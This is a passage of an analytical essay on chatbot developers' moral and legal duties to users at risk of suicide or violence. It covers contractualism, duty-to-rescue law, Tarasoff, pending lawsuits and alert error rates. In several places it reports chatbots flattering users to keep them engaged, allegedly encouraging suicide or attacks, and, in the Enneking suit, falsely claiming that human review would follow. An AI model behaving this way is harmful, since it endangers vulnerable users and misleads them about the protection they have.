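On the ex post version, the number of people who share the risk makes no difference. Measure 2 prevents five deaths in an average year. If those deaths are independent, the chance of a year with none is below 1%. The developer can therefore be almost certain that skipping the measure will result in someone's death, and that person's complaint outweighs anyone's complaint about a dollar. The same reasoning supports measure 3. It also seems to support withdrawal, since three people a year would still die.

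Aaron James, another defender of the ex ante version, describes a dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If people can object to actual outcomes, contractualists struggle to justify the risks of most public policy. If they can object only to expected outcomes, it is unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012), Fried concludes that many contractualist principles amount to adding up costs and benefits under another name, and that the others would forbid nearly all activity if applied to ordinary life, because most of what people do puts someone at risk.

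### Certain death for an unknown person

Although the ex post version may seem too strict, the ex ante version can seem too lenient. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) discusses a case by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau in which 100 labourers are about to till a field containing a mine that is certain to injure one of them. Only one villager can remove the mine, and she will catch pneumonia if she does. The injury is ten times as bad as pneumonia, but each labourer has only a 1% chance of suffering it. Each labourer's ex ante complaint is therefore a tenth as strong as the villager's, so the ex ante version permits her to leave the mine in the field.

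Reibetanz Moreau rejects this conclusion. Everyone knows that one labourer will suffer the full injury, and she thinks it doesn't matter morally that nobody knows which one. A chatbot developer is in a similar position if it is practically certain that its product will contribute to someone's death but cannot say whose.

Suikkanen tries to keep this advantage of the ex post version without forbidding useful activities. In his revised version, people can object both to the harm they suffered and to the risk they faced. In an example he borrows from Lenman's *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008), Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith, who has a complaint even if the gun does not fire. In the vaccine case, a child given vaccine 1 can object to a paralysed leg and to having faced a 100% chance of it. A child who dies after receiving vaccine 2 can object to dying and to having faced a 0.1%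 risk of it. If exposure to serious risk is a strong enough ground for complaint, the first child's combined complaint is stronger, and vaccine 2 is the right choice.

Suikkanen also answers the objection that ex post contractualists would have to ban activities such as aviation. Drawing on James and on Sune Holm, another defender of the ex post version, he points out that these activities also save lives. Some people would therefore die because of a ban, and everyone might be exposed to more risk.

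This reply could also count against withdrawing a chatbot. Some people in the UK survey said that a chatbot had helped them avoid a crisis. If one person died because the chatbot was withdrawn, their complaint would be as strong as that of someone who died because it remained available. When the strongest complaints on each side are equal, Scanlon would protect the larger number of people, so withdrawal would be right only if it prevented more deaths than it caused.

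Suikkanen shows that his revised view can be made to fit any plausible set of verdicts on such cases by adjusting how strongly people may object to risk. This protects the view from counterexamples, but a developer needs to know how strong those objections are before it can use the view to decide a hard case. Measure 2 is easier to decide because a death outweighs the loss of a dollar on any version of the view.

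### Precautions that the developer could justify to each user

Fried argues that ex ante contractualism leads back to cost-benefit analysis. Waisman, who takes the ex ante side, replies that this argument assumes people share risks and benefits evenly. Waisman agrees with Fried about such cases, but thinks they are rare. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* makes the related point that routine risky activities cannot be treated the way Frick treats the vaccines, as a set of individual gambles that all carry the same risk.

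Waisman's alternative is the *individualised feasibility principle*. A company must keep investing in safety until one of two things happens:

- the next step would cost each person who pays for it more than it is worth to each person at risk; or
- the next step would threaten the survival of the activity, which is the limit that Keating also defends.

The principle requires the city to buy the netting, because each resident would lose $2 and each worker would gain $2,500. Waisman contrasts this with a town of 25,000 people where the netting would cut the workers' risk by only 5%. There, the netting would cost each resident $400 and be worth $250 to each worker. The town need not buy it, because no worker would pay $400 for that reduction in risk.

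On this principle, the developer must take measure 2 if the risk is concentrated among 2 million users and the business can survive the cost. Whether it must take measure 3 depends on facts that the worked example doesn't give. Suppose 5 million under-18s use companion chat and would each lose $20 a year in value, and the four deaths would occur among 100,000 of them. The reduction in risk would be worth $520 a year to each of the 100,000, far more than the $20 that each of the others would lose.

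But shareholders would also lose $400 million. If a million shareholders split that loss, each loses $400 and measure 3 passes, but if only 1,000 split it, each loses $400,000 and measure 3 fails. It seems wrong for teenagers to have less protection because fewer people own the company. Giving less weight to losses that fall on the rich could reduce this effect, but Waisman leaves that adjustment for later work.

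The second limit may not rule out measure 3, even though that measure also ends companion chat for teenagers. Waisman confines the principle to socially beneficial activities and questions whether making cigarettes is one. If companion chat for teenagers is not socially beneficial, the fact that measure 3 would end it is no reason for the developer to reject the measure.

Waisman tests the principle by imagining what the city would tell a dead worker's family. An official relying on cost-benefit analysis would say that the netting cost more than it was expected to save, while one relying on Waisman's principle would say that the worker would not have paid for it either. A developer that skipped measure 2 could not tell the family of a user at acute risk that the user would not have paid for it, because the measure would have been worth $32.50 to that user and cost a dollar.

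A user in a suicidal crisis may not want protection at that moment, but under Scanlon's contractualism a developer cannot discount the user's complaint for that reason. Scanlon bases complaints on *generic reasons*, which people have because of their general situation, and one of his examples is the wish to avoid bodily injury.

A problem with Waisman's principle is that it takes no direct account of how many people are at risk. Ten workers and 10,000 workers may be entitled to the same reduction in risk, although ten deaths are likely in the larger group and probably none in the smaller. Waisman replies that cost-benefit analysis has odd results too, since it treats a 50% risk of death for two people like a one-in-a-million risk for a million people. He recommends applying both tests and using judgement when they conflict. They conflict over measure 2, so his principle supports the measure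 but doesn't show that the cost-benefit case against it is wrong.

### Identified and statistical victims

Measure 2 is worth $32.50 to a user at acute risk, but the developer may not know who those users are. Whether it knows matters a great deal on Frick's version of ex ante contractualism. Frick adds a third vaccine, which gives full health to 999,000 children but will certainly fail for 1,000 children whose names the doctors know. About as many children die as with vaccine 2, but Frick rejects the third vaccine because the doctors could not truthfully tell those 1,000 children that it was in their interest.

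Frick measures risk by the available evidence. If the developer cannot tell its users apart, each has the average risk as far as the developer knows, and measure 2 is worth only 65 cents to each. If a detector then picks out the 2 million at acute risk, the measure becomes worth $32.50 to each of them, and the developer must adopt it. Better knowledge increases what the developer owes, which gives it another reason not to investigate. Frick limits this incentive by excusing ignorance only when finding out would take more resources than one can reasonably expect, so a developer that could easily identify the users at risk would not be excused.

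*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes the simpler solution of discounting complaints by *objective* risk instead of the risk the evidence suggests. The 2 million users are in greater danger whether or not a detector has found them, so their complaint about the lack of human review is equally strong either way. This seems the better version to apply to a developer, since users should not lose protection just because the company knows little about them.

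Rüger argues that Frick's reliance on evidence also brings back the aggregation that contractualists reject. In Rüger's example, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes and forces a bystander to choose between letting the hostage in the weakest box die and letting the other 25 suffer a permanent disfigurement that lowers their quality of life from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see that a woman called Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualism requires saving her. If nobody knows who is in which box, each hostage's expected quality of life is 9.62 if the person in the weakest box dies and 9.52 if the others are disfigured. Frick's version of contractualism then requires the bystander to let that person die.

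The verdict depends on the number of other hostages. With fewer than 20, each hostage's prospects would be better if the bystander saved the person in the weakest box. With more than 20, their prospects would be better if that person died. Each individual's injury is the same in both cases, but in the second there are enough minor injuries to outweigh a death. Frick describes this as counting the numbers without aggregating. Rüger replies that a contractualist should not let the numbers count in this way, and prefers a revised ex post version of contractualism.

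Knowing who will be harmed can also lead a developer to save fewer people. Frick imagines a choice between rescuing one trapped miner and making the mine safer for 100 others, cutting each one's risk of death from 3% to 1%. Ex ante contractualism favours the rescue, although the safety work would save two lives on average. It favours the rescue even with a million other miners, when the safety work would save 20,000 on average. Frick accepts that this goes too far and would let other moral principles override contractualism when the numbers are large enough.

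Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler deny that identified people have any priority. They argue that all lives have equal worth, so a health programme has no sound basis for favouring patients it can identify over the larger number whom prevention might save. Frick's *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* responds to their argument. John's *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (2014) describes a similar conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He finds that ex ante contractualism fits common intuitions in many such cases, but perhaps not all.

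A developer could face this conflict when it divides its safety budget. Suppose that $100 million could prevent either five deaths among the 2 million users at acute risk or eight deaths spread evenly among the other 98 million. A consequentialist would prevent the eight. An ex ante contractualist would prevent the five, because the money would reduce each acute user's risk by 1 in 400,000 and each other user's by only about 1 in 12 million. Priority for those most at risk is plausible when the totals are this close, but harder to defend as the gap grows. Whether the developer must intervene for one particular user in danger is a question about rescue.

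### Whether people have a right against risk

Smith's complaint about the gun that did not fire suggests that people have a right not to be put in danger as well as a right not to be injured. An absolute right not to be put in danger would forbid driving, building and most other activities. Rights theorists therefore need to say when someone may impose a risk, and they usually appeal to consent and to benefit.

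Waisman accepts that free and informed consent can make an otherwise impermissible risk permissible, but doubts that an unemployed worker freely accepts the dangers of a factory job. Chatbot users can usually leave more easily than such a worker, so the developer has a stronger case that they accept the risk freely. But few of them know how often the chatbot fails people in danger. Someone who signs up for help with spreadsheets has not agreed to the greater risk they would face if they became depressed a year later. Minors are even less able to give informed consent.

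The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Waisman cites, considers it a key question how much the people exposed to a risk also benefit from it. The legal scholar Richard Wright would require more care from people who impose a risk to benefit themselves or a third party than from people who do so partly to benefit those exposed to it. On this reasoning, a company owes a passer-by more protection than it owes a willing customer.

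Chatbot users often benefit from the service, but its benefits cannot justify a risk that the developer could remove while keeping them. Retraining and human review leave the service largely intact, so a rights-based view requires measures 1 and 2, at least when the users at risk would gain more than they pay. Measure 3 does remove a benefit, but for most teenagers companion chat is entertainment, which is a weak justification for exposing some of them to a risk of death that they cannot properly consent to. The case for measure 3 is therefore strong, unless a safer version of companion chat would be enough. It is weaker if many of the excluded teenagers would lose real support.

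Vulnerable users have a stronger claim to protection because the usual reasons for leaving people to protect themselves are weaker in their case. A healthy adult can ignore a bad reply or close the app, but someone in crisis may be unable to do either and may suffer far more from the same reply. A company that designs a chatbot for companionship also has reason to expect lonely and distressed people to use it, so it cannot treat their vulnerability as bad luck.

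Poverty can make people vulnerable in a similar way. Waisman takes up Fried's example of a government that wants to put a toxic waste dump where land is cheapest. Waisman argues that residents of a poor area could reasonably reject this policy, because using it repeatedly would concentrate hazards in such areas. The same objection would apply to a developer that hired human reviewers only for the languages of its richest customers.

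The main weakness of rights-based views is that they do not settle which risks are serious or how much benefit justifies imposing them. A theorist who answers by weighing everyone's burdens and benefits together returns to consequentialism, and one who compares individual burdens returns to contractualism. A right against risk is therefore more useful for explaining why the developer owes its users a justification than for determining how much mitigation is enough.

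### Profit, intention and foresight

Many people think it especially wrong for a company to endanger its customers for profit. The best-known example is a report that emerged in litigation over the Ford Pinto, a car with a vulnerable fuel tank. According to Waisman, the report compared the cost of a device to prevent fuel-tank fires, $11 a vehicle or $137 million in total, with benefits of $49.5 million, which included preventing 180 deaths valued at $200,000 each. At $13 million a life, preventing those deaths would be worth more than $2.3 billion, far more than the device would cost. The report is therefore weaker evidence against cost-benefit analysis than its notoriety suggests. However, Waisman also cites studies in which people punish companies for relying on such analysis even when the companies place a high value on life.

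A chatbot might flatter its users to keep them talking, and the Raines allege something similar about GPT-4o. In a separate, invented example, suppose this flattery earns a developer $90 million a year and contributes to four deaths, valued at $52 million in total. The Hand formula would let the developer keep the flattering style if the lost revenue counts in full as a burden. A consequentialist would first ask whether users gain anything from the extra conversation. If they would rather have spent the time and money elsewhere, the revenue does not reflect a real benefit, and the developer should drop the style.

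Contractualists and rights theorists have further reasons to object. Scanlon allows complaints about unfairness as well as lost welfare, and it seems unfair for shareholders to keep income that depends on endangering customers. Wright's distinction also applies, because the developer imposes the risk mainly for its own benefit. But profit alone does not make it wrong to impose the risk. A warm tone might increase revenue because it comforts lonely people, and the people at risk would then share the benefit.

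According to the *doctrine of double effect*, intending a harm, as an end or as a means, is harder to justify than causing an equal harm as a foreseen side effect. One common test of intention is whether the plan would fail without the harm. A developer that uses flattery to retain users does not intend their deaths, since its plan would work at least as well if nobody died. But if it wants users to become emotionally dependent so that they keep returning, its plan would fail without that dependence. To the extent that this dependence is harmful in itself, the developer intends a harm, even though it only foresees the deaths.

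A developer who foresees a harm without intending it is not thereby excused from mitigating it, since consequentialists and contractualists judge the worked example without considering the developer's intentions. Intention matters more to whether benefits elsewhere could justify the harm. Someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intended harm is harder to justify than foreseen harm, might tolerate a small risk from a useful feature but reject an equal risk from a feature designed to create dependence.

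Lenman finds it hard to explain why intention should matter this much. One alternative he considers is the *Aim Consistency Principle*, which gives weight to the aims an action is consistent with, whatever the person intends. This would suit companies, whose employees may have many different intentions. Suppose a developer learns that flattery contributes to deaths and that a plainer style would serve users equally well, but keeps the flattery because it increases revenue. Its conduct is then hard to reconcile with the aim of helping users, even if every manager sincerely believes in that aim.

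## Whether a developer must step in when a user is in danger

The measures in the worked example protect users as a group. Sometimes a developer also learns that a particular user may be in danger, because its software flags a conversation and an employee reads it. The developer could then change how the chatbot replies, close the account, or tell a relative or the police. Someone who merely knows that another person is in danger often has no legal duty to act, but usually has a moral one.

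### The rule against a duty to rescue

Under the common law, the judge-made law that most US states inherited from England, nobody has to help a stranger in danger merely because they could easily do so. In Yania v. Bigan (1959), a mine operator allegedly urged a visiting businessman to jump into a water-filled trench and then left him to drown. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected the widow's claim because a competent adult had chosen to jump and the operator had no legal duty to pull him out. The court added that urging a child or a mentally impaired person to jump might be negligent, which could help families who allege that a chatbot encouraged someone in a suicidal crisis.

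The rule has exceptions for people who are more than bystanders. Anyone who creates a danger, even innocently, must take reasonable care to limit the harm, so a driver who hits a pedestrian has to get help. Some relationships carry a duty to protect, such as those between a school and its pupils or a jail and its inmates. And anyone who undertakes to protect another person must do so carefully if that person relies on the protection or ends up worse off because of it. In Erie Railroad v. Stewart (1930), a railway kept a watchman at a crossing although no law required one. A truck passenger who knew this heard no warning and assumed that no train was coming, and a federal appeals court held the railway liable for the collision.

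It is unclear whether a chatbot developer has a special relationship with its users. In a 2018 case about a student whose classmate stabbed her in a university laboratory, California's Supreme Court said that in such relationships one side depends on the other for protection, and the other has more control over the means of providing it. The duty to protect covers a limited community, not the public at large. A user who confides in a companion app every night may well depend on it, and the developer controls its safeguards. But when a service has more than 900 million weekly users, they are more like the public at large than like a university's students. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), the same court refused to hold church counsellors liable for failing to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist. A claimant will therefore need to show more than that a chatbot discussed the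 user's feelings.

### What Tarasoff required of therapists

In 1969 a psychiatric patient at the University of California told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. In Tarasoff v. Regents (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient is seriously dangerous to a reasonably identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that therapists in California now satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that only permit therapists to act, and four that recognise neither.

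Tarasoff concerned violence against someone else. In Bellah v. Greenson (1978), a California appeals court declined to extend the duty to warn to suicide, so a psychiatrist did not have to tell a patient's parents that she was at risk of killing herself. The psychiatrist might still have been negligent in treating her. Even if a court treated a chatbot developer like a therapist, Tarasoff would not by itself require the developer to contact a suicidal user's family.

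In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, would extend Tarasoff to AI companies and sees reasons to include self-harm. Lior argues that the companies have special knowledge of serious threats, and that disclosure is easier to justify for them than for therapists because they owe users much weaker duties of confidentiality. This describes the law correctly, but weaker privacy rules do not make disclosure any less harmful to the user. To limit the duty, Lior suggests that it should arise only after an automated system has flagged a user and humans have reviewed the case. A company could then avoid the duty by reviewing fewer cases, but Lior expects courts to reject that tactic as wilful blindness, at least where the company has clear evidence of serious harm.

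### The moral case for easy rescue

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the standard example in 1972. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though it will ruin their clothes. Singer's explanation is that people ought to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Under Scanlon's less demanding *rescue principle*, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, when doing so would take only a slight or moderate sacrifice. Anyone choosing principles for others to follow would have strong reason to want this one, because rescuers would give up little and that person might need rescuing too.

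Under both principles, a developer acts wrongly if it reads a credible account of an imminent suicide and does nothing when it could message someone the user had chosen for that purpose. Some legal systems also require easy rescues. Germany and France make it a crime to refuse one, and Vermont imposes a small fine. The common-law rule is therefore a choice that legislatures can change.

The principles give less guidance about how often a developer must act. Singer's principle requires people in rich countries to give away much of their income, because there is always another child to save. Scanlon avoids this by letting earlier sacrifices count towards the limit on what a person must give up. A developer also faces repeated demands to help. If 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning each week, that is about two every second. Each alert may cost little, but handling all of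 them is a large undertaking, so the cost of measure 2 (human review and alerts) matters in the worked example.

The developer's position also differs from that of the passer-by at the pond, who can see that the child is drowning and bears the burden of wading in. An employee reading a conversation may be wrong about the danger, and a mistake would mostly harm the user. An adult user may have asked the developer not to tell anyone. The case for easy rescue is therefore strongest for steps within the conversation, such as asking directly whether the user is safe, and for alerts that the user agreed to in advance.

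### Whether a harmful reply is something the developer does

People who cause a harm have greater obligations, both morally and under the common law, than people who fail to prevent one. The philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished starting or sustaining the events that lead to a harm from allowing events that began elsewhere to continue. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user who was already suicidal. It is more accurate to say that the developer contributed to the harm through its own actions than that it merely failed to prevent it, because the developer built the model and was running it at the time. This is true even though the user's despair began elsewhere, the developer meant no harm and tried to train the model not to reply in this way, and no employee wrote the words.

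If a chatbot helping with a spreadsheet misses a warning sign, such as a remark about poor sleep, the user is usually no worse off than if the chatbot had not existed, so the developer has at most allowed a harm rather than caused one. This changes if the chatbot has encouraged the user to confide in it instead of in other people.

In Dyroff v. Ultimate Software (2019), a federal appeals court set a similar limit on duty for social media, holding that a website owed no duty to a user who died after buying drugs from someone he met there. The court reasoned that the site's recommendations and notifications treated all content alike and did not create the risk. A developer would find that argument harder to make if its chatbot wrote the harmful reply.

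In Warren Quinn's 1989 account, whether someone does harm or merely allows it can depend on their motive. Quinn imagines a passenger on a driverless train who could stop it before it hits a trapped man, but lets it continue so as to reach five other people in time to save them. Quinn counts this as doing harm, because the passenger wants the train to keep moving. Similarly, a developer that keeps a flattering style because it prolongs conversations wants its chatbot to go on flattering people, though it does not want the resulting deaths. By Quinn's reasoning, keeping the style could count as doing harm, while failing to notice a fault that nobody wanted would not.

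If the harmful reply counts as the developer's own act, a claimant can rely on the ordinary duty of reasonable care and doesn't need to show a special relationship. The developer may also have created a danger that it must try to limit, for instance by having a person review the conversation. If the developer only allowed the harm, the claimant must show a special relationship or an undertaking, and the moral duty covers only fairly easy rescues. A developer therefore has a much weaker excuse for a chatbot that encourages suicide than for one that fails to call for help.

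### The British Columbia shooting

The most prominent example involves violence against others. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. Employees debated whether to tell the police, and OpenAI closed the account but did not report it. The user opened a second account. In February 2026 the user killed eight people and then died by suicide. OpenAI says it discovered the second account only after the killings.

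Survivors and bereaved families are suing OpenAI in a federal court in California for negligence and for aiding and abetting the Tumbler Ridge shooting. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian police. Thirty further complaints allege that executives responsible for public relations overruled the investigators (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies that these executives took part in the decision or that public relations influenced it. It says its reviewers did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that its policy required before a report to police (EconoTimes, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's government also sued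 in October.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person, according to the news blog Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Its best argument may be that no victim was named, if the evidence supports this. Its argument that the threat had to be imminent has less support in *Tarasoff*, which required only a serious danger and involved a killing two months after the threat.

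OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused this user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures are relevant to whether ChatGPT's replies were careful, but they do not show that OpenAI was right to keep quiet. The claimants could cite them as evidence of how many warnings OpenAI's systems had received. The claimants would still have to prove that a report in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting eight months later.

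The court may never decide these questions. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in September that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the user's conversations in full. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts when providers may disclose customers' messages, applies to ChatGPT. The ruling weakens any argument that federal privacy law prevents a developer from reporting a threat, though it does not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. Even where the Act applies, it lets providers disclose messages to American authorities in a life-threatening emergency.

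### Florida State University, Gavalas and Enneking

OpenAI makes a broader argument in a federal suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The claimant alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replies that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be harder for OpenAI to claim ignorance about Tumbler Ridge, where employees had reviewed the account. If courts accept that claim in Florida but not in California, a developer that reviews conversations will be more exposed to liability than one that does not.

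In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the suicide of his 36-year-old son Jonathan, who had come to believe he was in a relationship with its Gemini chatbot. The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* reports the allegation that Google's systems flagged the account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it. Google says that the conversation was fantasy role play, and that Gemini identified itself as an AI and referred Jonathan to a crisis line many times. In May Google asked a court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, apparently this one. It argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suited to product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

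Lior uses Gavalas to illustrate the need for a duty to protect, but the narrow duty Lior proposes might not cover that case, because software can flag an account 38 times without any employee reading the conversations. A better rule would also apply when a reasonable company would have arranged a review, since repeated flags should prompt one. The number of flags is still hard to interpret. Thirty-eight separate signs of danger would be alarming, but a detector might also flag a novelist every day for the same violent plot.

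The suit over Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in August 2025, best fits the exception for undertakings. According to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, his mother alleges that ChatGPT told him that describing an imminent plan would lead to human review and a call to the police. She says he described his plan for hours on the day he died, but the review system did not exist and nobody came. If this is true, he resembled the passenger in Erie Railroad, who relied on a watchman who gave no warning.

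OpenAI could reply that the model made a false statement and that the company promised nothing. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected a similar defence in 2024, when Air Canada denied responsibility for its website chatbot's wrong description of its refund rules. American courts do not have to follow that decision, and Enneking's mother would need to show that her son relied on the promise or that it left him in greater danger. A person waiting for the police might not call anyone else. Stopping the chatbot from claiming safeguards it did not have would have been the cheapest precaution against this harm, so the Hand formula would probably require it even if the developer had no duty to rescue anyone.

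In another suit, a North Carolina family alleges that Gemini helped their 13-year-old daughter plan her suicide on a school laptop. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the school's monitoring software sent a crisis alert that let adults intervene, while Google's products sent none. No court has ruled on the allegations. They suggest that an alert was technically possible, but families expect much closer monitoring of a child's school account than of an adult's private one.

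The reported rulings don't settle whether a developer must step in when a user is in danger, but a court has ordered one to take a protective step. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge required OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The alleged victim had gone to court and identified the danger herself, so the order does little to clarify what a developer must find out or report on its own. Neither California's nor New York's chatbot law requires alerts to relatives or the police.

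### How many alerts would be mistaken

Human review removes many of a detector's false alarms, but the share of remaining alerts that are mistaken depends on how rare the danger is. Suppose 10,000 of the 100 million users in the worked example will attempt suicide in a given week unless someone intervenes. A detector flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 9,000 people who are in danger and about 100,000 who are not, so roughly 11 in 12 alerts are mistaken.

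Now suppose that human reviewers read every flagged conversation and forward 90% of the flagged users who are in danger and 5% of those who are not. That leaves 8,100 correct alerts and about 5,000 mistaken ones. The same detector and reviewers would do far worse at finding people who plan a shooting if only ten of the 100 million users were planning one.

| Danger | Stage | Correct alerts per week | Mistaken alerts per week | Share correct |
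|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | Detector alone | 9,000 | about 100,000 | 8% |
| Suicide attempt | After human review | 8,100 | about 5,000 | 62% |
| Planned shooting | Detector alone | 9 | about 100,000 | 0.009% |
| Planned shooting | After human review | about 8 | about 5,000 | 0.16% |

These accuracy figures are invented, but the difference between the two dangers comes from how rare each one is, which better software cannot change. At ten minutes a case, human review of the 109,000 suicide alerts would take about 450 full-time reviewers. At $100,000 each, they would cost $45 million a year, which is within the $100 million budget of measure 2.

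Whether an alert is worth sending depends on how much harm a mistaken one does. If a correct alert does good worth *G* and a mistaken alert does harm worth *H*, the developer should send one when the probability *p* that it is correct satisfies

p > H / (G + H)

An unnecessary message to a friend whom the user chose is embarrassing but seldom serious. If it does a twentieth as much harm as a correct message does good, the developer should send one whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 5%. An unnecessary police visit is worse, and if it does half as much harm as a correct visit does good, the developer should call the police only when that probability exceeds a third. On these assumptions, the developer can rely on the detector alone to message friends but needs human review before calling the police.

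For planned shootings, reporting every case that passes review makes sense only if a correct report does more than about 600 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. That is possible if the police respond to most reports with a discreet inquiry, but unlikely if they send armed officers. A stricter threshold is therefore reasonable for reports about violence. However, OpenAI's requirement that a threat be imminent may be the wrong way to set it, because a detailed plan for next month can be stronger evidence than an angry remark about tonight.

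### Other costs of stepping in

Police visits can harm even people who need help. Officers sometimes use force on people in a mental health crisis, and a visit can end in involuntary hospital treatment. Attempted suicide is still a crime in some countries, so a developer that used the same procedure worldwide could expose suicidal users to prosecution. Contacting relatives can also do harm if abuse at home is causing the user's distress. Letting users choose the contact, as OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature does, avoids much of this danger.

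Reviewing users' conversations reduces their privacy even when no alert follows. In the example, employees would read the intimate conversations of about 95,000 people a week before correctly concluding that they were in no danger of attempting suicide.

A duty to step in may make people stop confiding, and this harm is the hardest to measure. The economist Griffin Edwards looked for this effect among therapists' patients in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), which compared US states before and after they adopted Tarasoff laws. It found that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5%, perhaps because some patients avoided treatment or hid their violent thoughts. The estimate seems high, since patients in therapy commit few homicides, and differences between states could have produced it. But it suggests that a duty to warn may cause some deaths as well as prevent others.

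The danger may be greater with chatbots, because some people use them to say things they would not tell another person. In the worked example, Measure 2 prevents five deaths a year. If more than five other users died each year because the prospect of an alert stopped them from seeking any help, the measure would increase deaths overall. A developer could test for this deterrent effect by introducing alerts to randomly chosen groups of users at different times and checking whether people in the earlier groups became less willing to mention suicidal thoughts.

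## Whether a developer must restrict or withdraw the product

Human review and alerts leave the chatbot available to everyone who already uses it. A developer can also reduce harm by offering the chatbot to fewer people, limiting how long they use it, or withdrawing it. Measure 3 in the worked example, ending companion chat for under-18s, is one such restriction.

### Care and activity level

A person's *activity level* is whether and how much they do something, as distinct from how carefully they do it. Steven Shavell's influential article *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) showed that negligence law controls care but mostly does not control activity levels. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell 2018) gives the example of a car trip. Driving carefully costs the driver $50, and the trip still exposes other people to an expected loss of $70,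 so it is worth making only if the driver values it at more than $120. But a careful driver owes nothing for accidents under negligence law, and so will make any trip worth more than $50 to them. Under strict liability, the driver would also have to pay for the $70 expected loss, and so would make only the worthwhile trips.

Once the developer in the worked example has adopted measure 1, it has taken reasonable care under the Hand formula and, like the careful driver, owes nothing for the 12 deaths a year that remain. It would still owe nothing if it doubled its users and all the costs and deaths doubled too, bringing the deaths to 24 a year.

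Shavell thinks courts avoid setting activity levels because they lack the information to do so. A court would have to decide how many miles a person should drive or how much an industry should produce, which is much harder than deciding whether someone drove carefully. The Third Restatement notes that negligence claims about an entire activity are uncommon. For Shavell, though, activity level differs from care only in that courts leave it out of the standard of care, and they may include it when the right level is obvious. A court might therefore treat an age limit as an ordinary precaution but refuse to decide whether companion chatbots should exist.

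The problem is smaller when the people at risk are customers who understand the risk. Diners who know how often a careful restaurant causes food poisoning will consider that when they decide how often to eat there. Most chatbot users don't know how often chatbots cause harm, and someone in a crisis is badly placed to judge. Strict liability usually corrects such mistakes by making the seller include the risk in the price. Shavell notes that it cannot fully correct them when the risk is death, because no payment compensates the person who dies. This is a reason to restrict access directly when users are likely to misjudge a deadly risk.

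### When the law asks whether a product should exist

Courts mostly avoid the question in product liability cases too, because the risk-utility test usually compares a product with a safer version of itself. The exception is a "manifestly unreasonable" design, one so dangerous and of so little use that the maker should be liable even if no safer version is possible. The Third Restatement's example is an exploding joke cigar.

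In *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, Toke (1996) opposed the exception while the Restatement was still in draft. Its supporters argued that consumers cannot appreciate some extreme risks, and that makers who had to pay for every injury would sell fewer dangerous products. Toke replied that claimants would use the exception to challenge cigarettes, alcohol and above-ground swimming pools, and that courts are poorly equipped to weigh the social value of whole categories of product. Courts had accepted liability for a whole category only three times, and legislatures overrode all three decisions.

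Companion chat for minors would probably not qualify. If 5 million under-18s use it, as assumed for measure 3, four deaths a year is an annual risk of about 1 in 1.25 million per user, and many people would dispute that the service has almost no value.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission may ban a product if no feasible safety standard would adequately protect the public, as it did with lawn darts in 1988. It can also order recalls, and American carmakers must recall vehicles with safety defects. Courts, however, rarely order a recall on their own. Under the Third Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive required the recall or the seller began one voluntarily and handled it carelessly.

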